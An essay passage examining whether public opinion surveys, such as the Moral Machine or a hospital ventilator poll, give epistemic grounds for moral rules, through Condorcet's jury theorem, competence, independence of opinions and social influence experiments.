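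Sometimes neither figure is believable. Goodin and Estlund cite the United States Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which about 98 per cent of voting senators supported. It is hard to believe that senators were either 98 per cent or only 2 per cent reliable on the matter. The better explanation is that they all relied on President Johnson's false account, so their votes were not independent.

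If the theorem's conditions hold, a cautious manager should adopt a rule only when it wins by at least a fixed number of votes. List shows that requiring a two-thirds majority works poorly under those conditions. With a competence of 0.55, about 55 per cent of a large sample will favour a correct rule, so the rule will almost never reach two-thirds, and a larger sample makes it even less likely to. Requiring two-thirds makes more sense if she doubts the conditions, or if she wants to protect minorities, which is a different kind of reason.

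### When there are more than two answers

Few moral questions have only two possible answers. The hospital could also allocate ventilators by lottery or give priority to younger patients. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority.

They keep the assumptions of independence and equal competence but require only that each respondent be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. If respondents choose among four options with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, it wins 87 per cent of the time with 101 respondents and almost always with 1,001. The correct option can usually win even when each respondent is more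 likely than not to be wrong, because the mistakes are divided among several options.

Accuracy improves slowly when voters are only slightly more likely to choose the correct option than any other. If the probabilities for three options are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct one is the outright winner only 49 per cent of the time among 1,001 respondents. List and Goodin tested four other voting methods, including some that use each voter's full ranking. For 51 voters with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the five methods chose the correct option between 67 and 78 per cent of the time. They conclude that the method makes little difference to accuracy once the electorate is reasonably large.

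Respondents can do better than a random guess and still fail to meet their condition. With four options, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time. If each respondent has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the correct rule but a 40 per cent chance of choosing one tempting wrong rule, a large poll will almost certainly pick the wrong one. The condition would fail in the same way on a moral question where many people make the same mistake.

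The theorem also applies only to the options included in the survey. Schamberger quotes a reply by Goodin and Spiekermann, who count an answer as correct if it is the best of those on offer. This standard works for a legislature that must pass or reject a bill, but it weakens the case for a poll-based norm. If cars should treat men and women alike, a survey that only lets people choose which sex to spare can at most identify the less bad of two wrong answers.

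### Averaging estimates

People who speak of the "wisdom of crowds" often have a different result in mind. In 1907, Galton studied an ox-weighing contest and took the median, or middle, of the visitors' numerical guesses. A guess that was too high could offset one that was too low, whereas a wrong answer in a two-way vote can only be outvoted.

The social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem describes how this works for the mean:

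squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses.

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose three doctors estimate how many of 100 patients will survive on a ventilator, and the true number is 60. They guess 45, 66 and 75, which average 62. Their errors are 15, 6 and 15, so their average squared error is (225 + 36 + 225)/3 = 162. Their guesses are 17, 4 and 13 away from the mean, so the variance is (289 + 16 + 169)/3 = 158. The average squared error exceeds the variance by 4, which is the square of the difference between the mean guess and the true number.

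Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of guesses, whether or not the guessers are competent or independent. The average's squared error is never greater than the average squared error of the individual guesses, but the average can still be far from the truth. If the doctors had guessed 75, 80 and 85, their average would be 20 too high, hardly better than a typical guess. For the average to approach the truth as the group grows, individual guesses must have no shared tendency to be too high or too low. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this condition essential and suspicious.

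Most moral survey questions ask for a choice rather than an estimate. Choosing between sparing a child and sparing an elderly man resembles reaching a jury verdict, and opposite errors can't average out because there is no midpoint between the options. The closest moral counterpart to Galton's contest is a question about how much weight something deserves, such as how much extra risk a car may impose on its passengers to protect a pedestrian. Conitzer and colleagues' argument about people who give loyalty too much or too little weight has this form. It requires that a correct weight exist and that people's errors balance around it.

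Taking the mean also requires a suitable scale. Suppose a survey asks how many elderly people's lives should count as much as one child's, and three respondents answer 1, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.33. If the survey instead asks what fraction of a child's life one elderly person's should count for, the same respondents answer 1, 1/2 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.58. That makes one child equal to about 1.7 elderly people, although nobody has changed their mind. Guesses of the ox's weight don't have this problem, because converting pounds to kilograms leaves the average guess at the same weight. The median also avoids it, because the middle answers to the two questions, 2 and 1/2, express the same ratio.

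Questions that ask people to grade an action, for example as wrong, permissible or admirable, fall between a vote and an estimate. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a theorem by Morreau (2021) on which the median grade becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows. Respondents must be independent and have the same tendencies, and the gap between their chances of grading too high and too low must be smaller than their chance of being exactly right. Most people can therefore be wrong, provided their errors fall evenly enough on both sides. But when the correct grade is the lowest on the scale, every error is too generous, so errors cannot offset each other. Each respondent must then be right more than half the time, which is Condorcet's original condition.

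## Check whether people are better than chance at moral questions

The hospital's survey supports the majority's view only if residents are more likely than not to answer the ventilator question correctly. Nobody can estimate that likelihood without saying what makes an answer correct, because it may be high by one standard and low by another.

### Three standards of correctness

Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018) defends the jury theorem as a guide to real politics and considers three standards of correctness that the theorem could use. Under moral realism, facts about what is morally valuable make some answers true and others false, whatever anyone thinks, so ranking patients by order of arrival could be wrong even in a city where everyone approves of it. Under moral conventionalism, a community creates its own moral norms, and the correct ranking is the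 one that the city's prevailing norms recommend. Under moral majoritarianism, residents have different values, so different rankings are correct from different points of view, and the city should adopt the one that is correct from the larger group's point of view.

Even under majoritarianism, the answer that wins a survey can be wrong, because residents can misjudge what their own values recommend. Suppose a resident cares most about saving lives but chooses order of arrival because she doesn't realise that it would save fewer. If enough residents make that mistake, the winning answer is wrong by the majority's own standard.

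The theorem does not require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires only that the standard of correctness not depend on who takes part, how they deliberate or how they combine their votes. Norms that a society constructed before the vote would qualify. The philosopher David Estlund also uses a minimal notion of moral truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, he says in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and few people think that nothing is unjust.

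The encyclopedia adds that the main difficulty in politics is often ambiguous questions rather than missing facts. "What should the self-driving car do?" could mean what is right, what the law requires or what the visitor would want as a passenger. If visitors read it differently, they were answering different questions, and a single figure for their competence would mean little.

### Schamberger's dilemma

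Schamberger argues that the theorem's conditions fail under each of these standards. He mainly has parliaments in mind, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to surveys.

Schamberger starts with realism. If moral facts don't depend on opinion, they don't keep changing or differ between countries, so competent majorities everywhere should find the same answers. According to the theorem, if two countries each surveyed 1,001 independent respondents who were each 55 per cent likely to be right, each majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the two would disagree on fewer than one question in 500. Real legislatures disagree far more than that. Some have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion on most political issues keeps shifting. Schamberger concludes that, if realism is true, either representatives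 are no better than chance at finding the moral facts or some other condition of the theorem fails.

Each legislator might still be competent alone, but disagree with legislators abroad because they vote with their party instead of judging independently. Schamberger also allows that politicians may well be reliable in certain countries or on certain subjects. His argument therefore counts against presuming that majorities are competent in general, but a proposer could still try to show that they are competent on a particular question.

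The Moral Machine gives mixed results on this test. Its clusters of countries mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in the strength, which is the pattern competent majorities would tend to produce. But majorities with a shared bias would tend to produce it too. Large groups whose members are each right 45% of the time agree with each other as reliably as groups whose members are each right 55% of the time, but on the wrong answer. So agreement between countries does little to establish competence, though disagreement is evidence against it. Countries may also disagree more than their separate preferences suggest. Eastern respondents put legality before youth, so a choice between an elderly man crossing legally and a child crossing against the signal could produce opposite majorities in different places.

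The other half of the dilemma concerns conventionalism and majoritarianism. Here the facts are easier to find, since representatives can learn what people believe from opinion polls, but many representatives are not trying to follow the polls. They vote by conscience, by party or for what they take to be the national interest, so any match between their votes and the community's norms or the majority's view is often a coincidence.

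A survey has a similar problem under conventionalism. A resident who is asked how the hospital should rank patients gives her own opinion rather than reporting the city's norms. The hospital could instead ask her what people in the city generally consider right, and she might answer well. But conventionalism, as Schamberger describes it, requires fairly broad agreement before a norm can serve as the standard. If the city splits 52 to 48, there may be no norm to find.

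Majoritarianism fits surveys better than parliaments. Schamberger mentions versions of the theorem in which the whole electorate votes and each person only has to identify the option that is correct from her own point of view. A respondent who gives her sincere moral opinion is trying to do this, and she is probably better than chance at it. His objection about motives is then much weaker, but it applies again if some respondents answer from conviction and others from self-interest.

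This success greatly weakens the epistemic case. The majority is right in this sense only relative to the people surveyed, so a worldwide survey and a national one could give opposite answers about the same car and both be correct. The result also gives the minority no reason to think they have made a mistake. Goodin and Spiekermann justify letting the larger group's answer prevail by calling this "democratically desirable", which sounds more like an appeal to giving people a fair say than to evidence. They add that there must be limits to prevent majority tyranny, but those limits need some basis other than the majority's opinion.

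Schamberger also objects that majoritarians cannot criticise a majority from outside. Where most citizens oppose same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to call a ban correct, even if she approves of such marriages herself. She could reject the Moral Machine's preference for sparing executives over homeless people only by arguing that the site's visitors had misread their own values. Most people who reject that preference make the stronger claim that the visitors' values were wrong, so for them the relevant standard is realism, or something close to it.

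### Could realists explain the disagreement?

A realist can reply that moral facts depend on local circumstances. Lying is usually wrong but may be right when it saves a life. Similarly, a country with many devout citizens might be right to give churches more money than a secular country does. Two parliaments could then make opposite decisions and both be correct. Schamberger thinks this is arguably the strongest objection to his argument, but he doubts that it explains much of the disagreement. Utilitarians think the right policy depends on people's preferences and interests, yet they rarely conclude that euthanasia should be legal in one country and illegal in another.

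He also imagines members of the British Parliament and the US Congress permanently trading places after living in each other's countries long enough to understand them. He guesses that the British would raise American health spending and cut military spending, although America's circumstances had not changed. The Moral Machine supports his reply more firmly, since visitors in Japan and France judged dilemmas generated in the same way, with the same facts stated for everyone. Different traffic or hospitals could justify different answers only if visitors assumed their own country's conditions applied in the drawings. The objection is stronger for a hospital survey, because a city with few ventilators might rightly adopt a different rule from a city with many.

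Another reply is that democracies are young and their decisions are converging. Same-sex marriage is the best example. Schamberger noted in 2021 that the number of countries allowing it was growing and that no parliament had reversed its own legalisation. He answers that convergence is much harder to find in economic and social policy, where a new government often undoes what the last one did. Countries can also converge on a mistake, he argues, and he gives the recent tightening of immigration and asylum rules as a likely case. His general point doesn't depend on that example, which supporters of those rules would reject.

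Moral progress would not help someone who has to program a car now, because the majority can still be wrong while opinion is moving towards the truth. A manufacturer who relies on opinion converging on the truth would need to know which way it is moving and how far it still has to go.

### Better or worse than a coin

Goodin and Spiekermann defend the assumption of competence by pointing out how little the theorem requires. Someone with no information and no leanings would answer at random, and anything relevant she learns should slightly improve her chances of being right. They write, in a passage Schamberger quotes, that "it is hard to see how people, in general, would be worse than random".

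Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, replies that a person could easily be "dumber than a coin flip". People's views are more or less systematic, so a mistake in the system produces the same error repeatedly. In a racist society, voters could be wrong about nearly every political question that involves race. Similarly, suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine believes that an executive's life is worth more than a homeless man's. If that belief is false, she will do worse than a coin on the dilemmas that depend on status, because she will get nearly all of them wrong.

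Estlund's reply exposes a gap in the argument for competence. A person with no leanings would do as well as a coin, but hardly anyone has no leanings on a moral question. Leanings make people better or worse than the coin depending on whether those leanings are right, which is the point in dispute. Goodin and Spiekermann do not deny that prejudice undermines competence, but they hope that giving every adult a vote reduces its influence by making voters more diverse. Schamberger accepts that biases could cancel out if similar numbers of people leaned in opposite directions, but says that someone would have to check this case by case.

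A person's general record doesn't settle the matter either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone may be right more often than wrong across all her judgements and still be wrong more often than right on a particular type. Almost everyone knows that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and respondents would score very well on a list of such questions. But nobody surveys people on whether a car may do something that everyone already condemns. Goodin and Estlund observe that people put an issue to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. Poll-based norms therefore concern the questions on which respondents' general good sense gives the least assurance that they are right.

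The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a different defence, based on variety. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* she treats majority rule as valuable partly because it tends to produce smart collective decisions. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) reports that she argues elsewhere that a group whose members think in different ways is often better than a group of very clever people who think alike. The argument draws on the "Diversity Trumps Ability" theorem. Members bring different methods of solving problems, and when they deliberate, the methods that work spread through the group. One resident might ask which ventilator rule saves the most lives, another might notice that that rule always turns away disabled patients, and after talking they could both see a problem that neither had seen alone.

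That mechanism works through discussion. People who fill in a questionnaire alone don't learn from each other, however diverse they are, so Landemore's argument supports a citizens' meeting much better than it supports an ordinary poll. Discussion also exposes people to what Williams calls a "Trojan horse", a self-interested proposal presented as a matter of justice. A car company might campaign for protecting passengers first and describe this as fairness to families. When competence is barely above one half, a campaign can make the majority likely to be wrong by misleading only a few people. Suppose respondents begin at 0.51 and the campaign reduces one in ten of them to 0.31. Average competence falls to 0.49, and among 10,001 independent respondents the majority's chance of being right falls from about 98 per cent to about 2 per cent.

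Better evidence of competence exists where people share a value and disagree only about facts. *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, by Berger and Sales, studied United States presidential elections between 1980 and 2016, assuming that nearly all voters want the economy to grow. Voters' opinions of how the economy had done correlated fairly closely (0.67) with actual growth, measured as the yearly change in average income after tax. Income growth also helped to predict whether people voted for the party in power, but the effect almost disappeared once the statistical model included what voters believed about the economy, which suggests that growth affected votes because voters noticed it. The paper estimates that if voters had judged economic progress at random, the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections.

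Berger and Sales set aside disagreements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. Their study could reassure the hospital about residents' factual beliefs, such as whether there are enough ventilators. But it can't show that residents are right to put a patient's chance of recovery ahead of her place in the queue, because no income statistic or hospital record contains the answer.

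### Reading competence from the vote

Goodin and Estlund infer two possible levels of competence from the size of a majority, and the same inference works when there are several options. Suppose 40 per cent of residents choose recovery, 30 per cent arrival, 15 per cent a lottery and 15 per cent priority for the young. Either recovery is the correct rule and residents had a 40 per cent chance of choosing it, or another rule is correct and their chance was no higher than 30 per cent.

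Two results from the Moral Machine show how little a vote count alone can tell us about whether people are better than chance at moral questions. The gap was 0.35 both for sparing lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers and for sparing people of higher status over people of lower status. If we treat each decision as an independent vote, about 67.5 per cent favoured the more popular side in both comparisons. Many people would accept the preference for the lawful and reject the preference for high status. They must then say that the same pool of visitors had a competence of 0.675 on the first question and 0.325 on the second. They may be right, but they must be relying on their own moral views, because the votes were the same in both cases.

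The make-up of a majority can help show whether people judged the question on its merits or sided with their own group. Goodin and Estlund imagine a racially charged vote that divides 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black. The voters might be 90 per cent accurate, but it is more natural to suspect that everyone voted with their own race. Goodin and Estlund would want a district-by-district breakdown before believing otherwise. In the Moral Machine experiment, men shared the preference for sparing women, so simple self-interest is an unlikely explanation. But both sexes may hold a prejudice, such as the belief that men should always sacrifice themselves for women.

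### Would ethicists or AI models do better?

A respondent's competence matters less if nobody else is more competent. Estlund points out that we would not put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote, because most people know too little and a few know much more. Surgeons can point to patients who recovered as evidence that they are among those few. Professional ethicists are trained in argument and know the past debates, but they have no comparable record of correct moral answers.

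Schamberger notes that eminent philosophers and economists persistently disagree about questions such as how to distribute wealth. If disagreement between parliaments is evidence against their competence, as in his test, disagreement between philosophers should also be evidence against theirs. Training may still help with narrower tasks, such as noticing that an argument for ranking patients by their prospects of recovery would also justify discriminating against disabled patients. A hospital can use that skill without assuming that ethicists' final verdicts are more reliable than anyone else's.

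If ethicists are better judges, though, the hospital must weigh their skill against the larger number of residents. A panel of eleven independent ethicists, each with a competence of 0.7, would reach a correct majority about 92 per cent of the time. A survey of 1,001 residents would be right only 74 per cent of the time if their competence were 0.51, but 99.9 per cent of the time if it were 0.55. A difference of four percentage points in residents' competence, which nobody has measured, therefore determines whether the panel or the survey is more reliable.

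Comparisons with AI models have the same problem. Delphi's developers scored it by how often it matched crowdworkers' labels. If the crowd was wrong about a situation and Delphi was right, the test counted Delphi's answer as an error, so the score could not have shown Delphi improving on the crowd. Scoring a model against ethicists would have the same problem, with ethicists' answers as the standard. Asking the public whether they prefer a model's advice to an ethicist's would measure how persuasive or agreeable the advice is. A model could score high on any of these tests whether it is right more often than people, equally often or less often.

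### Evidence without an answer key

Williams compares votes with thermometers to explain why the difficulty is so hard to resolve. To trust a thermometer's reading, early chemists had to know it was accurate, but to check its accuracy they had to know the temperature already. Similarly, we trust a vote because the procedure is reliable, but we can check its reliability only if we know which decisions were correct. The problem is just as serious for anyone who would rather rely on experts. One way out is to define the temperature as whatever the thermometer shows. A proposer could likewise define the right rule as whichever rule wins the poll, but she could then no longer offer the poll as evidence of anything beyond its own result.

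Williams recommends what philosophers of science call a coherentist solution. Coherentists justify beliefs by how well they support one another, without treating any one of them as the foundation. A proposer who took this approach would test her respondents against several checks, none of them definitive.

She could begin with moral questions that almost no one now disputes. Schamberger himself says we have good reasons to think democracies were right to abolish slavery and to prohibit discrimination against minorities. The hospital might therefore ask residents whether ventilators should go to the highest bidder, or to patients of one race before another. If residents often approved of either, they would be poor guides to harder cases. Rejecting both is necessary but easy, so the proposer would still need a reason to think that the harder ventilator question resembles the ones they got right.

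Factual beliefs are easier to check. The hospital knows how many patients in each group survive, so it can ask residents to estimate those numbers and see whether most of those who estimate well still favor ranking by recovery. If support comes mainly from people who think the ranking would save ten times as many lives as it would, a factual error explains the size of the majority. The proposer could also check whether patients with poor chances of recovery, who stand to lose, support the ranking. Their support would be better evidence than support from healthy people, because self-interest can't explain it.

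A proposer might also let respondents discuss the question and see whether they change their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation usually improves judgement but can also spread misleading evidence or the views of a bad opinion leader. A change of mind after discussion is therefore useful evidence only if the proposer can identify its cause, such as a factual correction or an objection that respondents had not considered.

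The strength of the evidence from these checks depends on how much more likely the results are if respondents are competent than if they are not. Suppose the manager starts out thinking that residents' competence on ventilators is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, and has no view about which ranking is right. If residents do well on her checks, and she judges that competent residents would be three times as likely to do so as incompetent ones, she should become 75 per cent confident that their competence is 0.6. She should then be about as confident in the answer that wins a 600 to 400 vote, and better checks could make her more confident.

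## Check whether the opinions are independent

Even if residents do better than chance, the jury theorem's figures hold only if their answers are also independent. The hospital can stop residents from copying each other by surveying them in private, but Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say it is a mistake to conclude that this makes their answers independent.

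People who never meet can still make the same mistake if a common cause shapes their answers. Suppose the local newspaper exaggerates how many lives the hospital would save by ranking patients by recovery. A thousand residents read the report and lean towards recovery for the same bad reason. If one of them is wrong, the report has probably misled people, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann also list a shared language, shared concepts and shared circumstances such as noise or heat as common causes. For moral questions, upbringing can be added to the list, since people who went to the same schools and places of worship may have learned the same prejudice.

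They contrast such cases with doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Each additional doctor adds new evidence, unless something about the patient spoils every test. A thousandth resident giving a moral opinion adds much less, because she is mostly interpreting facts and arguments that the other 999 have already encountered.

### How many opinions a poll contains

Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If r is the average correlation between two respondents' being right, then n respondents give as precise an average as

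n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0 the answers are independent, and when r is 1 everyone is right or wrong together. With 1,000 respondents and an r of 0.1, the effective number of opinions is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. It can never exceed 1/r, so a million respondents would also count as about 10. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the formula to repeated answers from a language model, and calculate that at this correlation the hundredth answer adds less than a hundredth of an independent one.

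Nobody knows r for the ventilator question, so these figures are illustrative. The manager cannot work it out from her survey, because a split of 550 to 450 looks the same whether residents judged independently or a newspaper pushed them all in one direction. To estimate how often people are wrong together, she would need many similar questions with known answers, which she lacks on moral matters.

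The effective number describes how much the share of correct answers varies from one question to another. If 1,000 respondents have a competence of 0.55 and r is 0.1, that share typically differs from 55 per cent by about 16 points, compared with 1.6 if r were 0. A difference of 16 points is easily enough to make the majority wrong.

How often that happens depends on the form of the correlation. A common model is the beta-binomial, in which each question has its own rate of correct answers and respondents answer independently at that rate. The rates vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the curve's two parameters as p(1 − r)/r and (1 − p)(1 − r)/r, or 4.95 and 4.05 when p is 0.55 and r is 0.1. The majority of a very large group is right whenever the question's rate is above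 one half, which has a probability of about 0.62 under this curve.

Under a different model, the majority can be much more accurate with the same correlation. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models a group in which, with some probability, all members copy a single answer, and otherwise they judge independently. If the probability of copying is 0.1, then r is also 0.1, but the majority loses its advantage on only one question in ten.

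| Respondents | Independent | Beta-binomial, r = 0.1 | All copy one answer a tenth of the time, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.954 |
| 10,001 | above 0.9999 | 0.62 | 0.955 |

So it would be a mistake to calculate the poll's reliability by putting an effective number of 10 into Condorcet's formula. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits the general point to Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 how to calculate the best and worst majorities compatible with a given competence and correlation.

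Some correlation is also harmless. Suppose the 1,000 respondents are 500 married couples and each couple always agrees. The average correlation between respondents is about 0.001, and the effective number is 500. Braha and de Aguiar describe a 2017 result by Pivato showing that large electorates can remain reliable if people's opinions are correlated mainly with those of people near them. The dangerous common causes are those that reach a large part of the sample, such as a national broadcaster or a religion that most people grew up in.

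### When the evidence misleads most people

A defender of the jury theorem can try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Suppose we consider only cases in which the newspaper's report was misleading. Learning that one resident is wrong then tells us nothing more about her neighbour, because we already know what both of them read. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this version the conditional jury theorem. It requires that respondents be independent given the facts, which can include every common cause, and that each be more likely right than wrong whatever those facts are. As in Condorcet's version, the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

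But the requirement of competence is now much harder to meet. Residents may be right about most questions a hospital could ask them, but they are probably wrong about most questions on which the newspaper misled them. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Competence is plausible if we leave the common causes unspecified, but independence is plausible only if we specify them in detail, which picks out the cases in which most people go wrong.

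*Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (2013) introduced a competence-sensitive jury theorem that resolves the tension. The theorem keeps independence given the facts but allows competence to fall below one half in some circumstances. Respondents need only a tendency to competence, which means their competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, it must be 0.55 at least as often as 0.45, and 0.7 at least as often as 0.3. Larger groups are then more reliable than smaller ones, but they do not approach certainty. Their reliability approaches the probability that the facts favour the truth, plus half the probability that the facts favour neither side.

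Suppose each resident has a 0.7 chance of being right on 60 per cent of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 40 per cent. One resident is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A large crowd is almost always right about the first group of questions and almost always wrong about the second, so its reliability levels off at 0.60. Eleven residents already reach 0.58.

The manager would see a split of about 70 to 30 on either type of question. If she cannot tell which type the ventilator question is, she should be about 60 per cent confident in the majority's answer, whether she surveyed 1,000 people or 100,000. She would learn more by checking the newspaper's figures, because that could reveal whether the evidence on this question misleads people.

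Without a tendency to competence, a crowd can do worse than its members. Suppose each resident has a 0.9 chance of being right on 40 per cent of questions and a 0.45 chance on the other 60 per cent. Each resident is right 63 per cent of the time overall, but the majority in a very large crowd is right only 40 per cent of the time.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

Common causes can mislead people who never communicate, but in practice people also hear each other's opinions. The best experiments on the effect of hearing others' opinions use factual questions, so researchers can measure whether it brings people closer to the truth.

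In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich for 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw either no new information, the group's average estimate, or everyone's individual estimates.

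Between the first and fifth rounds, students who saw other people's answers moved their estimates closer together and grew more confident. The group's error did not fall significantly, so the greater agreement and confidence were largely unjustified.

The students' first estimates also show that keeping people apart is not enough. The students made them before seeing anyone else's answers, yet the median was too low on all six questions, and more than 50 per cent too low on three.

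Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence can also make group estimates more accurate. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones. A few people have far more influence than others in a centralised network, so their mistakes spread to everyone else.

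In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of network centralisation depends on how people's estimates were distributed before any influence took place.

Discussion may help more than seeing numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial estimates.

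On the questions people had not discussed, averages of their revised estimates improved by less than 3 per cent, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gains from discussion. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said that they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more varied between groups. Each group could therefore correct some of its members' mistakes without spreading its own mistakes to the rest of the auditorium.

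None of these experiments shows that discussion or influence makes moral opinions more accurate. Discussion can help on a factual question because a participant who knows the answer can convince the others. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), a later experiment, studied whether small groups could agree on moral questions and found that people who were confident in moderate opinions were important in resolving disagreements. Agreement is worth having for other reasons, but it can increase without a noticeable gain in accuracy, as it did among the students in Zurich.

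### Respondents who ask an AI model

If many respondents consult the same AI model, the model becomes a common cause of their opinions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice changed their judgements even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence on them. Respondents may also use a model while taking a survey. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34 per cent of participants on an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The figure may be lower for a survey like the Moral Machine, where people only have to click on one of two options and so have less reason to seek help.

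A small share of such respondents could decide the result. Jury theorists use the term "opinion leader" for a source that others copy, and Braha and de Aguiar report a 1989 finding by Boland and colleagues that one influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. Suppose each of 1,001 residents has a one-in-five chance of repeating a chatbot's answer and otherwise judges independently, with a 55 per cent chance of being right. If the chatbot is wrong, the expected share of correct answers is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 per cent, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. If the chatbot is right, the expected share is 64 per cent, so the majority is almost certainly right. The poll is therefore about as reliable as the chatbot, even though about four in five residents judged independently.

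Karge (2026) expresses this kind of copying as a correlation in *Bridging Dependence*. If the chatbot is also right 55 per cent of the time, the correlation between two residents is only 0.04. That is well below the 0.1 in the earlier examples, yet the majority is no more reliable than a single resident, because the one-fifth who copy all give the same answer.

A chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time would make the majority right about 90 per cent of the time, which is much better than one resident. But the hospital could have got the same answer by asking the chatbot. The problem is worse if an AI company runs the poll to decide how its own model should behave. The company would be checking its model against public opinion that partly came from the model, and if the model had spread a mistake, the poll would show public support for that mistake.

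### Reducing shared error

Surveying more people of the same kind does little to correct for a shared influence on their opinions. A random sample of the city accurately represents its residents, including any prejudice they share. A proposer who wants independent evidence should look for people whose opinions have different origins. Suppose the hospital surveys 100 people in each of ten countries, with a correlation of 0.1 within each country and none between them. The effective number of opinions rises from about 10 to about 92. The true figure would be lower, since people in different countries increasingly read the same websites and use the same AI models. Such a sample is also useful only for the epistemic ground, because the ventilator rule will not bind most of the people in it.

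The proposer can also test for particular common causes. She could compare residents who read the newspaper's report with residents who did not, or ask respondents whether they used an AI model and repeat the survey in person. If both groups favour recovery by similar margins, the suspected cause probably did not create the majority. This only works for causes she has thought of, and if everyone in the city absorbed an assumption in childhood, she has no comparison group. If she wants respondents to discuss the question, the auditorium experiment suggests using many small groups with no contact between them, so that one persuasive speaker cannot mislead them all.

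Another remedy tries to detect when the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people which answer is right and how many others will give each answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and even those who know that it is Harrisburg expect most people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses.

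If 60 per cent of residents chose recovery but predicted on average that 75 per cent would, the method would select order of arrival, which got 40 per cent instead of the predicted 25. That would be good evidence for order of arrival if its supporters understood the case for recovery and had noticed a flaw in it. But a moral opinion can be surprisingly popular for worse reasons. Suppose residents predict that only 5 per cent will say the hospital should treat one race before another, because people who hold this view usually hide it. If 15 per cent then choose this racist rule, the method will select it.

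A proposer who used the method for ventilators would therefore need an independent reason to think that the people with the unexpectedly common view know something the others don't. She also could no longer claim that the hospital is following the majority, since the method is useful only when it overrules the majority.

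## Test the epistemic claim against majorities now judged wrong

Nobody can look up the answer to the ventilator question. But pollsters have asked Americans about moral issues since the 1930s, and some of those issues now have an answer that almost everyone accepts. A proposer can test the epistemic claim by checking how often the majority in the old polls gave that answer.

Someone testing the claim should choose her questions before she looks at the results, or she will pick the ones that became notorious. For each question she needs the date, the exact wording, who answered and how they split. She should also record what courts, legislatures or experts held at the time, because a poor record for majorities matters less if those who would have decided instead did no better.

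Question wording matters even in the best-known series. Carroll reports in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* that when Gallup first asked about such marriages, in September 1958, 4 per cent approved and 94 per cent disapproved. His article says the question was about marriage between "whites and non-whites", while a note to its table has "white and colored people". Both versions concern whether people approved of such marriages, not whether the marriages should be illegal. In January 1965, Gallup asked about laws that made marriage between black and white people a crime, and the public split 48 to 46 in favour of the laws. Three years later, 73 per cent still disapproved of the marriages. A proposer who read the 1958 result as 94 per cent support for a ban would probably have exaggerated that support.

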